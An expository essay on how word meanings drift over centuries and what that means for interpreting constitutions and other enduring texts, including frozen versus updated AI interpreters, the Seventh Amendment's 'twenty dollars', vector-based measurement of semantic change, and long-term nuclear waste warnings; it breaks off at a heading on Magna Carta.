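# Semantic change over centuries and the problem of freezing an interpreter's language

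## The problem of an old text and the interpreter's language

Semantic change is a shift in what a word means while its form stays the same. It happens in every living language and usually does little harm, because few people need to understand conversations from a century ago. It matters for texts that people still obey long after their authors have died, such as constitutions, charters, treaties and scripture. Most of the words in the US Constitution of 1787 are familiar to English speakers today, but a reader has to work out whether they meant the same thing then.

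Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, compares interpreting a constitution to reading a thirteenth-century letter. The reader has to learn what the words meant at the time and how the grammar worked. It also helps to know who was writing, since the same sentence may mean one thing from a baron preparing for war and another from a bishop writing about a church council. Hardly anyone would read such a letter by the conventions of twenty-first-century English. Unlike an old letter, however, a constitution must still be applied to disputes that its drafters never saw.

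Suppose a community adopts a text that it means to live under for centuries and appoints an AI system to apply the text to cases. The builders can train the system once, at the founding, and never change it (a frozen model), or they can retrain or replace it from time to time as the language changes (an updated model).

The advantage of freezing an interpreter is that it will read the same dispute in the same English a hundred years later, and nobody can change the law by quietly changing the machine that reads it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes something similar, a stored AI mind that an institution could consult about its founding values. The disadvantage is that the model stops learning. It has no knowledge of inventions, institutions or court rulings that came after its training, and people will question it in an English that drifts further from its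 own. Any mistake its builders made also stays in place.

An updated model can follow the questions that people actually ask, and its builders can repair mistakes, but it may misread the old text. A model that learned its English in the twenty-third century may give an eighteenth-century word its twenty-third-century meaning without anyone noticing. Two successive versions may also decide the same case differently although nobody has amended the text, and this can happen even if no word has changed its meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a different interpretive strategy can substantially alter a model's behavior even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. A new version could therefore differ from the last in how it interprets rules as well as in its vocabulary.

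Constitutional lawyers have debated a similar dilemma for decades. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) apply it to the "constitutions" that developers now write to set the values of AI models. They warn that a document that is too fluid no longer constrains anyone, while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent its society. They propose continually revising the document while keeping a core of commitments relatively fixed. This is mostly impossible where a state's founders have deliberately made revision hard, so the pressure to adapt falls on the interpreter.

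### Sense, application and doctrine

People who claim that the meaning of a constitution has changed may have any of three different events in mind.

One kind of semantic change is a change in a word's sense, or what it means. The phrase "domestic Violence" in Article IV of the US Constitution referred to riots and insurrections, so a reader who takes it to mean abuse within a family misunderstands the sentence. Lawyers use the term "original public meaning" for what a legal text's words conveyed to competent readers when it was adopted. In *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, McGinnis and Rappaport (2024) test for this meaning by asking what a reasonable and knowledgeable reader would have understood, whatever the drafters may have privately intended.

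A word's application, the set of things it covers at a given time, can change while its sense stays the same. "The President of the United States" has had one sense since 1789 but has referred to a different person every few years. Green (2006), in *Originalism and the Sense–Reference Distinction*, bases a theory of constitutional interpretation on this point, which he takes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. In Green's theory, the framing fixes the sense of a constitutional expression, but its reference depends on facts about the world, which the framers may have misjudged or which may have changed since.

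Green was responding to a disagreement on the Supreme Court in 2005. Justice Scalia reasoned that because constitutional meaning cannot properly change, outcomes cannot either, while Justice Stevens reasoned that because outcomes can properly change, meaning can too. Both assumed that outcomes change only if meaning does. Green rejects this premise because a fixed sense, combined with new facts, can yield a new outcome.

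Doctrine is the body of rules and tests that courts build on a text's words to decide cases. Solum's *Originalist Methodology* gives the example of "freedom of speech", a phrase with little linguistic content on which judges have built a very rich body of law. The First Amendment's text restricts only "Congress", yet current doctrine also applies it to the executive and the courts. Judges can replace a doctrine without changing the words or their sense. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court allowed punishment for speech that created a "clear and present danger", and in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) it replaced that test with the narrower one of "imminent lawless action". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) uses these cases to argue that a model applying legal rules would have to account for how and when the rules change.

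An interpreter therefore needs knowledge from different dates. They must know the language of the founding to determine the text's sense, present facts to apply it, and rulings up to last week to state the doctrine.

### Twenty dollars

The Seventh Amendment, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in civil suits "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars". Readers don't seem to need a historical dictionary to understand this, because the dollar is still the country's unit of money. A reader in 1791 and a reader today would agree that a claim for nineteen dollars is too small.

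Twenty dollars in 1800 had roughly the buying power of $360 in 2023. The limit once kept small debts away from juries, but it now excludes almost no cases, because hardly anyone brings a federal suit over so little. The clause covers far more disputes than it did because prices rose, even though nobody amended it.

Hamburger (2025), in *The Value of Jury Rights*, thinks the Seventh Amendment's twenty-dollar threshold echoed an older English floor, and that the drafters did not blunder by forgetting inflation. In England the common law courts heard claims above forty shillings, and the right to a civil jury began at that floor. On his account, the drafters were not judging which cases deserved the expense of a jury. Americans of the period defended such floors even when inconvenient. In 1785 New Hampshire's legislature authorized proceedings without a jury for claims up to ten pounds, and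 the next year the state's courts repeatedly held the statute unconstitutional.

The drafters of the Seventh Amendment also knew what inflation was. A Virginia law of 1780, which Hamburger quotes, cited the depreciation of paper money and set the limit for cases before a single justice of the peace at two hundred pounds of tobacco, or its value in paper. At least one legislature of the founding era had therefore tied a legal threshold to a commodity, but the drafters wrote only a dollar amount. A student note in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2005 argued that the lack of an inflation provision deserves respect as an informed decision, though it also argued that the clause could no longer be applied in a way true to its purpose. If the omission was deliberate, an interpreter who silently raised the figure to keep up with prices would be rewriting the clause.

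However, Solum contends in *Originalist Methodology* that "dollar" almost certainly meant the Spanish silver dollar, a coin of 416 grains, and he faults the Harvard note for assuming that it meant the modern banknote. Twenty such coins weigh 8,320 grains, a little over seventeen troy ounces. If Solum is right, the word's meaning may have changed too, and readers miss the change because the word is so familiar.

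Michael L. Smith (2023), in *Originalism and the Meaning of "Twenty Dollars"*, asks how a judge today should apply the phrase and finds no single answer. The judge might use the value of the silver, the auction price of the old coins, Congress's current definition of a dollar, or even Spain's present currency. Smith's results range from twenty modern dollars to about $7,000, with another at a little under $400.

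One solution is to state the sense of "twenty dollars" more generally, as twenty of whatever unit Congress defines as a dollar. James Heaney, a blogger who replied to Smith, reaches much the same reading through the clause that gives Congress power over coinage. On this reading, the silver coin is only what "dollar" referred to in 1791, and the sense has stayed the same while the referent has changed. Smith remains unconvinced that there is one correct answer, but this reading fits how the threshold still operates, at twenty current dollars. The dispute shows that the line between sense and application depends partly on how specifically one states the sense, and a dictionary of 1791 would not settle how specific to be.

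Doctrine under the same amendment has also changed. The Supreme Court once described the right as one to "a trial by a jury of twelve men" (quoted in Justia's *Composition and Functions of Civil Jury*), but since 1973 it has accepted civil juries of six. It made a larger change in 2024, when it held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants whom the Securities and Exchange Commission pursues for civil penalties over securities fraud are entitled to a jury. For about a century, the Court had let federal agencies bring enforcement cases before their own tribunals without a jury, largely on a theory of "public rights", a phrase that, as Hamburger points out, does not appear in the Constitution. The meanings of the amendment's words did not change in 2024, but a lawyer relying on a 2023 textbook, or an AI whose training text stopped in 2023, would be wrong about whether these defendants are entitled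 to a jury.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that developers train on text to predict the next word of a passage. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After billions of such adjustments, the weights determine how the model reads and writes. The model has no built-in dictionary, so whatever it has learned about the meaning of "dollar" comes from the contexts in which writers used the word in the training text.

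*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Like most models, it then had a second, much smaller round of training on examples of requests and good answers, which taught it to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Luo and colleagues built those answers from documents written before 1913, because answers by modern writers or models would have introduced modern language.

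TypewriterLM has a knowledge cutoff of 1913, which means its training text stops at that year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) defines the idea formally. For a cutoff τ, developers may train on a text σ only if date(σ) ≤ τ, in both the first and second rounds of training. Developers apply this less strictly in practice, and Luo and colleagues note that even modern models have effective cutoffs that differ from the reported ones.

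A training cutoff fixes a model's language at a date, which suits an interpreter who wants to preserve the sense of a text. It also fixes the model's knowledge of facts and case law, which matter for application and doctrine. Ordinary training offers no obvious way to separate the language from the knowledge, since the model learns both from the same sentences.

A version is one particular set of weights. For example, ChronoGPT, one of the model families that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys, has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text from before its date. Developers of commercial models usually change much more than the training text between versions, including the model's size and the methods used in the second round of training, so a new reading of an old clause can have several causes. A frozen model is a single version that stays in service. Users can still give it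 a new document with a question, and the document informs that answer without changing the weights.

### Freezing a model now and rebuilding one for the past

When a community adopts a text today, freezing the interpreter's language is simple in principle. The builders keep using a current model, whose training text already contains today's language.

It is too late to preserve an interpreter from the time of the US Constitution or Magna Carta. A model frozen in 2026 would preserve the English of 2026 and more than two centuries of commentary on what the Constitution ought to mean. An interpreter with the language of 1787 would have to be a historical model, trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. Developers of such a model deliberately create a gap between its training time and its time of use. *Wieszcz-XIX* observes that one line of research treats such gaps as a defect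 to minimize.

An easier approach is to tell a present-day model to read as though it were 1787. The evidence is discouraging, though most of it comes from economics and finance, where researchers want forecasts that don't draw on knowledge of the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) collects several of the results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recalled economic figures even when told to respect an earlier date limit, and Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore its knowledge left a 52% gap to true ignorance. These tests concern remembered facts, so they are only indirect evidence about word senses. For language itself, Luo and colleagues judge that prompting a modern model to imitate historical English is insufficient, because modern patterns of word use persist underneath.

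Rebuilding the language of a past period is in some ways harder than freezing a model at a founding. Someone who freezes a model can draw on abundant text and ask living readers whether the model understands the words as they do. Someone who builds a historical model has only the texts that survived and that later people selected and scanned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from one collection of digitized books from Harvard's libraries, and most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900. A model with a cutoff of 1787 could use none of that nineteenth-century text, and no reader from 1787 is alive to check its answers.

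## How words change meaning and how fast

An interpreter who reads an old text in later English can lose some of its meaning. How much depends on how many of its words have changed meaning and whether a reader would notice. Linguists classify these changes by comparing a word's earlier and later meanings.

A word's meaning can narrow or broaden. In Old English, *hund* was the ordinary word for a dog. It became *hound* and narrowed to mean a hunting dog, while *dog*, which apparently once named a powerful breed, broadened to cover the whole species. If a medieval village had taxed every *hund*, a modern reader who took the word to mean a hunting dog would exempt the sheepdogs without noticing the mistake.

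A word can also become less or more favorable. *Awful* worsened from "full of awe" to "terrible", and *nice* improved from "foolish" in Middle English to "pleasant". Other changes apply a word to a different thing. In metaphor, the two things resemble each other. *Broadcast* meant scattering seed over a field before English speakers began to use it in the early twentieth century for radio, which spreads a signal in a similar way. In metonymy, the two things are associated but not alike, as when lawyers call a court's judges "the bench" after the seat they sit on.

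### How a new sense takes over

These labels compare a word's old and new meanings but don't explain how speakers got from one to the other. *Regularity in Semantic Change*, by the linguists Elizabeth Traugott and Richard Dasher, gives an influential account in which a new sense usually begins as an inference that listeners draw from the old one.

The word *want*, for example, came into English from Old Norse with the sense "lack". People usually wish for the necessities they lack, so anyone who heard that a family wanted bread could infer that the family wished for it. At this stage the wish is only an inference, and a speaker can cancel it by saying that a man wants wit but does not wish for any. Once speakers rely on the inference often enough, they start using *want* to convey the wish on purpose, and eventually they use it where "lack" makes no sense, as in "I want to leave". "Wish for"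 is then a separate sense of the word. The two senses coexist, possibly for centuries, until the older one fades or survives only in set phrases such as "for want of a nail".

A word's old and new meanings can coexist for a long time. English speakers were using *want* for "wish" by the eighteenth century. Yet *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) found that in books from the 1900s, the words closest in use to *wanting* were still "lacking" and "deficient". By the 1990s, the closest words were "wanted" and "wishing".

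Most new uses never get that far. *Losing My Composure* (Jenkins, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) cites Traugott's later point that a change requires some people to use a word in a new way and others to take it up. Events can speed this up, as they did for *atomic* after 1945, and a new use can also recede. *Word-Centered Semantic Graphs for Interpretable Diachronic Sense Tracking* (Kolli, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tracks *trump* through the *New York Times Magazine* from 1980 to 2017. In 1980 its neighbors were card-game words such as "diamond" and "heart". By 1990 a separate group had appeared around "developer" and "casino". The card game dominated again in 2010, but in 2015 it had gone and the neighbors were political. This isn't a typical semantic change, because it is partly a surname crowding out a common noun, but it shows two uses competing in one body of text.

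The middle stage, when senses A and B coexist, is the difficult one for legal interpretation. An interpreter who knows the language of the year a text was drafted still has two candidate senses and can choose between them only from context. The same is true of a model frozen in that year.

### How fast languages replace words

In the early 1950s the American linguist Morris Swadesh tried to put a rate on vocabulary change so that he could date the separation of related languages. His method, glottochronology, starts from a list of basic meanings that every society needs to express, such as "hand", "water", "two" and "to die". It assumes that every language keeps about the same share of its words for these meanings in each thousand years, much as a radioactive substance decays. If r is the share kept per thousand years and t is the time in thousands of years, the share c that survives is

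c = rᵗ

Swadesh compared the English of about AD 950 with modern English on a list of 215 meanings and found 85% agreement. He found 70% agreement between classical Latin and modern Spanish, which are two thousand years apart; this works out to a little under 84% per thousand years. Twelve such tests, by several scholars, gave rates from 76% to 85%, and Swadesh thought the rates were too similar to be a coincidence.

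For a later list of 100 words, linguists generally use a retention rate of 86% per thousand years. At that rate, a language should keep about 93 of the 100 words after 500 years (the square root of 0.86 is about 0.93). Two sister languages lose words independently, so the share they still have in common after t thousand years is r²ᵗ, where r is the retention rate. After 500 years, that share is 86%. At the same rate, English would have lost only three or four of the 100 words since 1787.

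The assumption of a constant rate did not hold up. In 1962 Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt published counterexamples in both directions, showing that Icelandic had kept its basic words unusually well while some Inuit communities had replaced theirs very quickly. *Which languages have changed the most drastically in the last 1000 years?* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, attributes the Inuit change to speakers avoiding any word that was, or sounded like, the name of someone who had recently died. The word might return a couple of generations later if anyone remembered it.

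The error is clearest in Greenland, between two closely related forms of speech. Guy (1982), in *Bases for New Methods in Glottochronology*, cites Bergsland and Vogt's retention rates of 53.7% per thousand years for East Greenlandic and 97.2% for West Greenlandic. Two languages that split a thousand years ago and changed at those rates would share about 52% of the word list, while the standard formula predicts 74%. Applied to 52%, the formula would date the split to more than 2,100 years ago.

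Rates also differ between meanings. Guy reports estimates from Austronesian languages in which the word for "five" has a 99% chance of surviving a thousand years and the word for "to play" only 59%. *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history* (Pagel, Atkinson and Meade, 2007) investigates the cause of such differences, using 200 basic meanings in 87 Indo-European languages. The researchers grouped the words for each meaning by common descent and used the languages' family tree to estimate how often speakers had replaced each word. The slowest meanings, such as "two" and "who", had at most about one replacement in 10,000 years, and the fastest, such as "dirty", had about nine. The researchers then counted how often people use the words in modern English, Spanish, Russian and Greek. They found that speakers had replaced common words more slowly,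 and that frequency accounted for about half of the variation in rates.

Later work supports a weaker version of this. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication. In it, Pagel and Meade (2018) found that words for one to five are replaced at the same very slow rate in the Bantu and Austronesian families. This confirms that words for low numbers are stable, but it doesn't test the effect of frequency across the whole vocabulary. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* compares more than a thousand word pairs between Latin and Spanish, and as many between ancient and modern Greek, and finds only a weak link between frequency and change.

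All these figures measure lexical replacement, in which one word replaces another for the same meaning, rather than semantic change. The two are connected because Swadesh counted a word as kept only if it still expressed the same meaning. By that rule, English has lost its old word for "dog". *Hound* survives, but its meaning narrowed, and *dog* broadened to replace it. The figures don't measure how many surviving words have changed meaning, though, so "86% per thousand years" does not predict that 14% of an old charter's words will mislead. Lexical replacement is also less dangerous for an interpreter than semantic change, because readers look up unknown words but usually don't look up familiar ones.

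### Measuring change of meaning

Researchers use word vectors to measure semantic change across a whole vocabulary. A word's vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program computes from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors for "lacking" and "deficient" are close together.

Hamilton and colleagues applied this to books in English, French, German and Chinese, with up to two centuries of text per language. They computed a set of vectors for each decade, using the four words on either side of every occurrence. The coordinates of two separately computed sets are arbitrary, rather like two maps of one town with north at different edges, so the program rotates one decade's vectors until they fit the next decade's as closely as possible. The rotation leaves the distances between words within a decade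 unchanged. The program can then compare a word's earlier vector x with its later vector y by their cosine distance:

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

The method recovers many known changes. With the best of three ways of computing vectors, seven of the ten English words that moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s had genuinely changed meaning, including *gay*, *wanting* and *headed*. *Romance* was a false positive that ranked high because some scanned novels carried advertisements. Another of the three ways flagged *male*, whose meaning had not changed, because writers had started using it in discussions of gender equality. A large cosine distance therefore shows that a word appears in different contexts, which may reflect a new sense, a new application of the old sense, or only a new topic of discussion.

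From these measurements Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws. The law of conformity holds that frequent words change meaning more slowly. The law of innovation holds that, among words of equal frequency, those with more senses change faster. They expressed both in one formula, in which a word's rate of change Δ depends on its frequency f and on a score d for the number of senses:

Δ ∝ fᵃ × dᵇ

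In every collection, the exponent a was negative (−1.24 to −0.30) and b was positive (0.08 to 0.53). The score d measured how varied a word's contexts were, based on whether its neighbors also tended to occur with one another. It was not a count of dictionary senses.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the laws described language or were produced by the method of measurement. They took English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled the text among the decades, so that every "decade" held the same mixture and no word could have changed between them. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. A second control, using repeated samples from 1999 alone, gave a similar pattern. A rare word's vector is computed from few examples, so its vectors from two samples differ more by chance,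 and the method counts this difference as change.

Frequency and number of senses together explained 68% of the variation in the real text and 60% in the shuffled text, so some of the effect survived the test. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably matters, but only a little, and that the number of senses adds almost nothing once frequency is in the model. A year later, the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) described the debate over such laws as still open. Jenkins and colleagues later had people rate 49 English and German compound nouns decade by decade, and found only a small tendency for compounds to become less transparent, weaker than linguists had supposed.

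So an interpreter cannot safely assume that the common words of an old text have kept their meanings and check only the rare ones.

Wang (2025), in *AETAS*, applied these controls to legal language, using the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Between the 1750s and the 1850s, *justice* moved by 0.57 and *transportation*, the shipping of convicts overseas, by 0.53, both among the largest shifts in the vocabulary. Part of the shift in *justice* was trivial, because the word came to be used mostly after a title, as in "Mr. Justice Bray". Such uses rose from under 1% of occurrences in the 1750s to more than three-quarters by the 1850s, but the distance was still 0.51 when Wang filtered them out. *Transportation* became rare as the punishment disappeared, falling from 2,283 occurrences to 62. However, when Wang shuffled the texts across time, no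 word's movement stood out clearly from chance (the lowest p-value was 0.18), so the historical explanation is plausible but not established by these measurements alone.

### Sixty legal words since 1950

One vector per decade also blends all of a word's uses into an average. Ezoe and Hisano (2026), in *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes*, published in September, instead compute a vector for each occurrence of a word in its sentence. Their program groups the occurrences in each decade into clusters of similar use, then matches each decade's clusters to the next decade's so as to minimize the total distance moved. Longer comparisons go through the decades in between, so the 1950s connect to the 1970s only by way of the 1960s. The squared change then splits exactly into two parts:

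(total change)² = (change between clusters)² + (change within clusters)²

The program can also trace the change to particular pairs of clusters and pull out typical passages from each. Its overall scores have a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.75 on 46 English words and 0.82 on 50 German words, about the same as simpler methods achieve. Unlike those methods, it also identifies when a change happened and which uses were responsible.

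Ezoe and Hisano applied the model to 60 legal words, chosen from the contents pages of law textbooks, in US court opinions from 1950 to May 2024. A language model first selected 258,480 passages, from about 100,000 opinions, in which a court was interpreting one of the words. For 53 of the words, one change between decades stood out from the rest of the word's history. This result is less impressive than it may seem, because each word has only seven such changes, and the largest of any seven numbers will often exceed their average by as much as the threshold required.

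The meaning of *expectation* changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. Earlier passages typically concern an expectation of being paid, while later ones typically concern a "reasonable expectation of privacy", a phrase from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court case behind the modern test for when the police have conducted a search. *Privacy* also changed most between those decades. A shift from the legal scholar William Prosser's classification of privacy lawsuits to the language of police searches accounted for 37% of the change, although the two clusters involved held only 2.5% of the word's uses. The date is slightly uncertain, since other ways of preparing the data put the peak a decade earlier.

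A court ruling can evidently change how judges use an ordinary word within about ten years, far faster than any change in Swadesh's tables. But the sense of *expectation* probably didn't change, since a reader today easily understands a 1950 opinion about an expectation of pay. Legal doctrine changed, and judges began using the word very often for a new purpose.

The selected passages for *standing* go from "standing trees" to a plaintiff's standing to sue, and those for *warrant* go from facts that "warrant an inference" to search warrants. Neither legal sense was new. The Fourth Amendment had used *warrants* this way since 1791. So the model detected a change in which existing use the selected passages represented. Ezoe and Hisano don't claim that their clusters match a word's senses. They capped the number of clusters at five, and 471 of the 480 word-decade analyses reached that limit.

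Researchers can therefore detect that a legal word's use has shifted, and often roughly when, but someone still has to read the passages to decide whether the word's sense, its application or only the doctrine around it has changed. None of these studies gives a rate of sense change that a founder could use to predict how many words of a new constitution readers will misunderstand in 300 years.

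## How long a text stays readable

An old text becomes unreadable as some of its words die out and others stay in use but change their meaning. The King James Bible of 1611 has many examples of both. Hardly anyone now knows *besom*, *emerod* and *caul*, but readers notice that they don't know them and can learn from a dictionary that a besom is a broom. Readers get no such warning when Paul writes that the living "shall not prevent them which are asleep", which sounds as though the living won't stop the dead from doing something. In 1611 *prevent* could still mean "go before", and Paul is saying that the living will not reach Christ ahead of the dead.

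*Prevent* is a false friend, a word in an old text that looks familiar but meant something else when the author wrote it. Mark Ward, who wrote a book about reading the King James Bible today, told the website Bible Gateway that false friends are "words we don't know we don't know".

In "He who now letteth will let", *let* means "hinder", nearly the opposite of its modern meaning. The sentence refers to someone who holds evil back, but a modern reader may think it refers to someone who permits it. Old English had one verb for "allow" and another for "hinder". Their forms became identical, and the second verb then died out except in phrases such as "without let or hindrance". Strictly speaking, this *let* did not change its meaning, but the effect on the reader is the same as if it had.

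The preface to the Revised Standard Version, a twentieth-century revision, lists more such words, as quoted by Logos, a Bible software company. Some of them would matter in a legal text. *Allege* meant "prove", whereas lawyers now allege things they have not yet proved, and *demand* meant only "ask". *By and by* meant "immediately", but Bible Gateway points out that it now suggests "eventually". If an old statute had ordered a sheriff to release a prisoner by and by, a modern sheriff would think the release could wait.

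Ward defined a false friend as a word that is still in use but meant something different in 1611, in a way modern readers are unlikely to notice. He later conceded, in *Answering a Few More Objections to Authorized*, a post on the site By Faith We Understand, that whether the difference goes unnoticed depends on the reader. One of his examples was *incontinent*, which appears in a list of human failings and meant "lacking in self-restraint". The modern medical sense is so odd there that many readers will suspect a mistake, whereas the most dangerous false friends have a modern meaning that fits the sentence.

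### Four old texts side by side

The lines below come from texts between 250 and about 1,000 years old. The last three translate the same verse of Genesis.

| Text | Line | What a present-day reader can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Independence, 1776 | "let Facts be submitted to a candid world" | Every word looks familiar, but *candid* meant "fair-minded", not "frank" |
| King James Bible, 1611 | "the serpent was more subtil than any beast of the field" | The sentence is easy, but *subtil* meant "crafty" |
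| Wycliffite Bible, about 1395 | "the serpent was feller than alle lyuynge beestis of erthe" | Most of it, after some puzzling over the spelling, but not *feller* ("more cunning") |
| Old English Genesis, late tenth century | "seo næddre wæs geapre þonne ealle þa oðre nytenu" | Perhaps *wæs*, and *ealle* and *oðre* with a hint; the rest needs a translator |

The Old English line comes from a passage in The Open University's *English through history (Part 1)*, which asks whether people would recognize it as English. It also contains a false friend, *næddre*, which is the ancestor of *adder* but meant any snake. A reader who knows the modern word would therefore think of the wrong species.

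In *How far back in time can you understand English?*, the linguist Gorrie tells a single story whose English gets a century older every few paragraphs, from the year 2000 back to 1000, imitating the writers of each period. He judges that written English has been remarkably stable for 300 years, and that anyone who can read *Harry Potter* can read *Robinson Crusoe* (1719).

From 1600 back to 1400, much of the difficulty is spelling. Writers wrote *vntroubled* and *euents* because they treated *u* and *v* as one letter, and medieval scribes used þ for *th*. Many words become recognizable once the reader knows these conventions. Somewhere around 1300 or 1200, most readers hit what Gorrie calls a wall. The French and Latin loanwords that fill modern English become scarce, so a writer of 1200 uses *pinunge* for "torture". Further back, word endings show who did what to whom, and word order is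 freer.

Gorrie asks his readers to notice where they start to struggle and where they give up. This test works well for dead words and strange grammar, but it can't detect false friends, because a reader who has misunderstood a familiar word doesn't struggle. An Old English law may even be safer from this kind of misreading than the Declaration of Independence, because anyone applying the law would know they needed a translator, while most readers of the Declaration see no need for help.

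### Icelandic, and what slows change

Icelandic has changed much less than English. Many Icelanders can read the sagas, mostly from the thirteenth century, in editions with modern spelling. One Icelandic learner, commenting on Gorrie's essay at The Dead Language Society, was surprised at how easy the old language was. That is only an anecdote, but the languages' histories make the contrast plausible. Iceland was remote and had few later settlers, and its language kept most of its word endings. English lost most of its endings and absorbed thousands of French words after the Norman Conquest.

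Icelanders also studied a prestigious old literature in school and tended to make new words out of old ones instead of borrowing them. This keeps the vocabulary looking old but can create false friends between old and modern Icelandic. *Sími*, revived from an old word for a thread, now means "telephone", and *skjár*, which once meant a membrane stretched over a window opening, now means "screen".

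Similar influences later slowed change in English. Medieval scribes often modernized a text as they copied it, but a printing press could produce thousands of identical copies. Dictionaries and schools then spread one standard form of the language, and generations of churchgoers heard the same English Bible. These influences overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Print, dictionaries and mass schooling have held spelling and grammar in place much better than meaning. All three were well established by 1900, yet *wanting* still moved from "lacking" to "wishing" during the twentieth century. Stable spelling and grammar may even make words that have changed meaning harder to notice, since a sentence from 1790 in modern spelling looks much like one from last week.

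### The odds for a single clause

Slow change adds up over a whole clause, because one changed word can be enough to alter what the clause requires. Suppose each key word has a probability p of changing its main sense in any given century. It keeps that sense for t centuries with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. If a clause has k key words that change independently of one another, the probability that all of them keep their main senses is

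(1 − p)ᵏᵗ

Suppose p, the chance that a word's main sense changes in a given century, is 3%. Each of a clause's eight key words then has an 89% chance of keeping its main sense for four centuries, and on average fewer than one of them will change. The chance that all eight keep their main senses is 0.97³², or about 38%, so the clause will more likely than not contain at least one word with a new main sense.

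The 3% is an assumption. The retention rates that Swadesh and others calculated are no substitute, because they count replaced words. The result depends heavily on p, as these figures for a clause with eight key words show:

| Chance of change per word per century | Clause untouched after 100 years | After 400 years | After 800 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| 3% | 78% | 38% | 14% |
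| 5% | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% | 0.1% |

The formula also treats the words as independent, which they often aren't. When an institution disappears, for example, several terms connected with it may change meaning together. This clustering makes a clause more likely to escape change, but a clause that is affected may have several changed words. If all eight words always changed together, the clause's chance of surviving four centuries would be 89% instead of 38%.

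A changed word also does little harm if the reader notices it. If readers noticed half of the changed words and looked them up, the effective value of p would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the chance of reading the clause correctly after four centuries would rise to about 62%. A list of a text's known false friends could therefore help a great deal.

### Warnings meant to last 10,000 years

Designers of nuclear waste warnings have had to plan for much longer periods. US regulators wanted buried waste to stay isolated for 10,000 years, and people who cannot read a warning might drill into the waste by accident. At p = 3%, the chance that all eight key words in a warning would keep their meanings for that long is far less than one in a billion.

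In 1980 the US Department of Energy convened specialists to study how to keep future people from disturbing buried nuclear waste. Their report, the Human Interference Task Force's *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities* (1984), concluded that good communication could significantly reduce the risk of intrusion, perhaps for thousands of years. The task force proposed permanent markers, widely distributed records and a universal symbol for buried hazardous waste, which it hoped would outlast changes of language.

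Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in signs and communication who advised the task force, expected every language to decay until nobody could understand it. In *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982), he therefore proposed a relay of messages, so that none would have to survive more than a few centuries of language change. The builders would write the first message for only three generations, in ordinary modern English with pictures. A second message would ask people to rewrite the warning in about 250 years, in whatever form then worked best, and to pass on the same request.

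Covering 10,000 years this way takes 39 renewals. If each had a 99% chance of success, the whole chain would have about a 68% chance, and at 95% each it would have about 14%. These estimates are somewhat too low, since people might still understand an old message after one missed renewal. But Sebeok saw that nothing could guarantee that later generations would obey the request. He wanted a self-perpetuating committee of experts, an "atomic priesthood", to make sure they did. The committee would know the truth about the site, while a legend and an annual ritual would make everyone else superstitious enough to stay away. He admitted that the curses on the pharaohs' tombs had not stopped robbers.

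A later panel rejected this sort of deception. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports the work of thirteen experts, in two teams, on markers for a waste site in New Mexico. Both teams wanted truthful messages, and one argued that people who found part of a message false might not believe any of it.

The panel thought that ordinary readers would become unable to understand the inscriptions fairly soon. One team, which included the linguist Frederick Newmeyer, wrote that linguists cannot predict how language will change and that only experts would be able to read the inscriptions after a number of centuries. Yet the team considered written language more important than symbols because it is less ambiguous. It noted that the alchemical and occult symbols of 500 years ago are now harder to interpret than the words for the same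 things. When team members showed people the task force's proposed symbol, which had a downward arrow to indicate buried waste, some thought it meant they should dig there.

So the team relied on future scholars. It assumed that literacy, which had lasted some 6,000 years, would continue, and that the many surviving books, grammars and dictionaries would let someone read the major languages of the twentieth century. It recommended short, plain messages in the six languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, side by side, so that a reader who knew one could decipher the others. The markers also had to be enormous, because the team doubted that anyone would bother to translate an ordinary plaque.

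The experts then estimated the chance that people drilling for water would interpret the markers correctly, assuming the markers survived. For a society with roughly today's technology, Newmeyer put it at 99% after 200 years, 85% after 500, 70% after 1,000 and 30% after 10,000. His teammates' estimates for 10,000 years ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures cover the whole marker system, including earthworks and pictures, and the system only has to convey that digging is dangerous. A constitution has to convey much finer distinctions, and pictures can't help much with those.

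Both the relay and the panel's design depend on later people rewriting the message, but a relay that replaced each version with the next would also pass on every mistranslation. One of the panel's draft inscriptions deals with this problem by asking future readers to add translations in their own languages but leave the original in place, because later readers may need it to understand the translations.

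## Magna Carta's words from 1215 to Edward Coke

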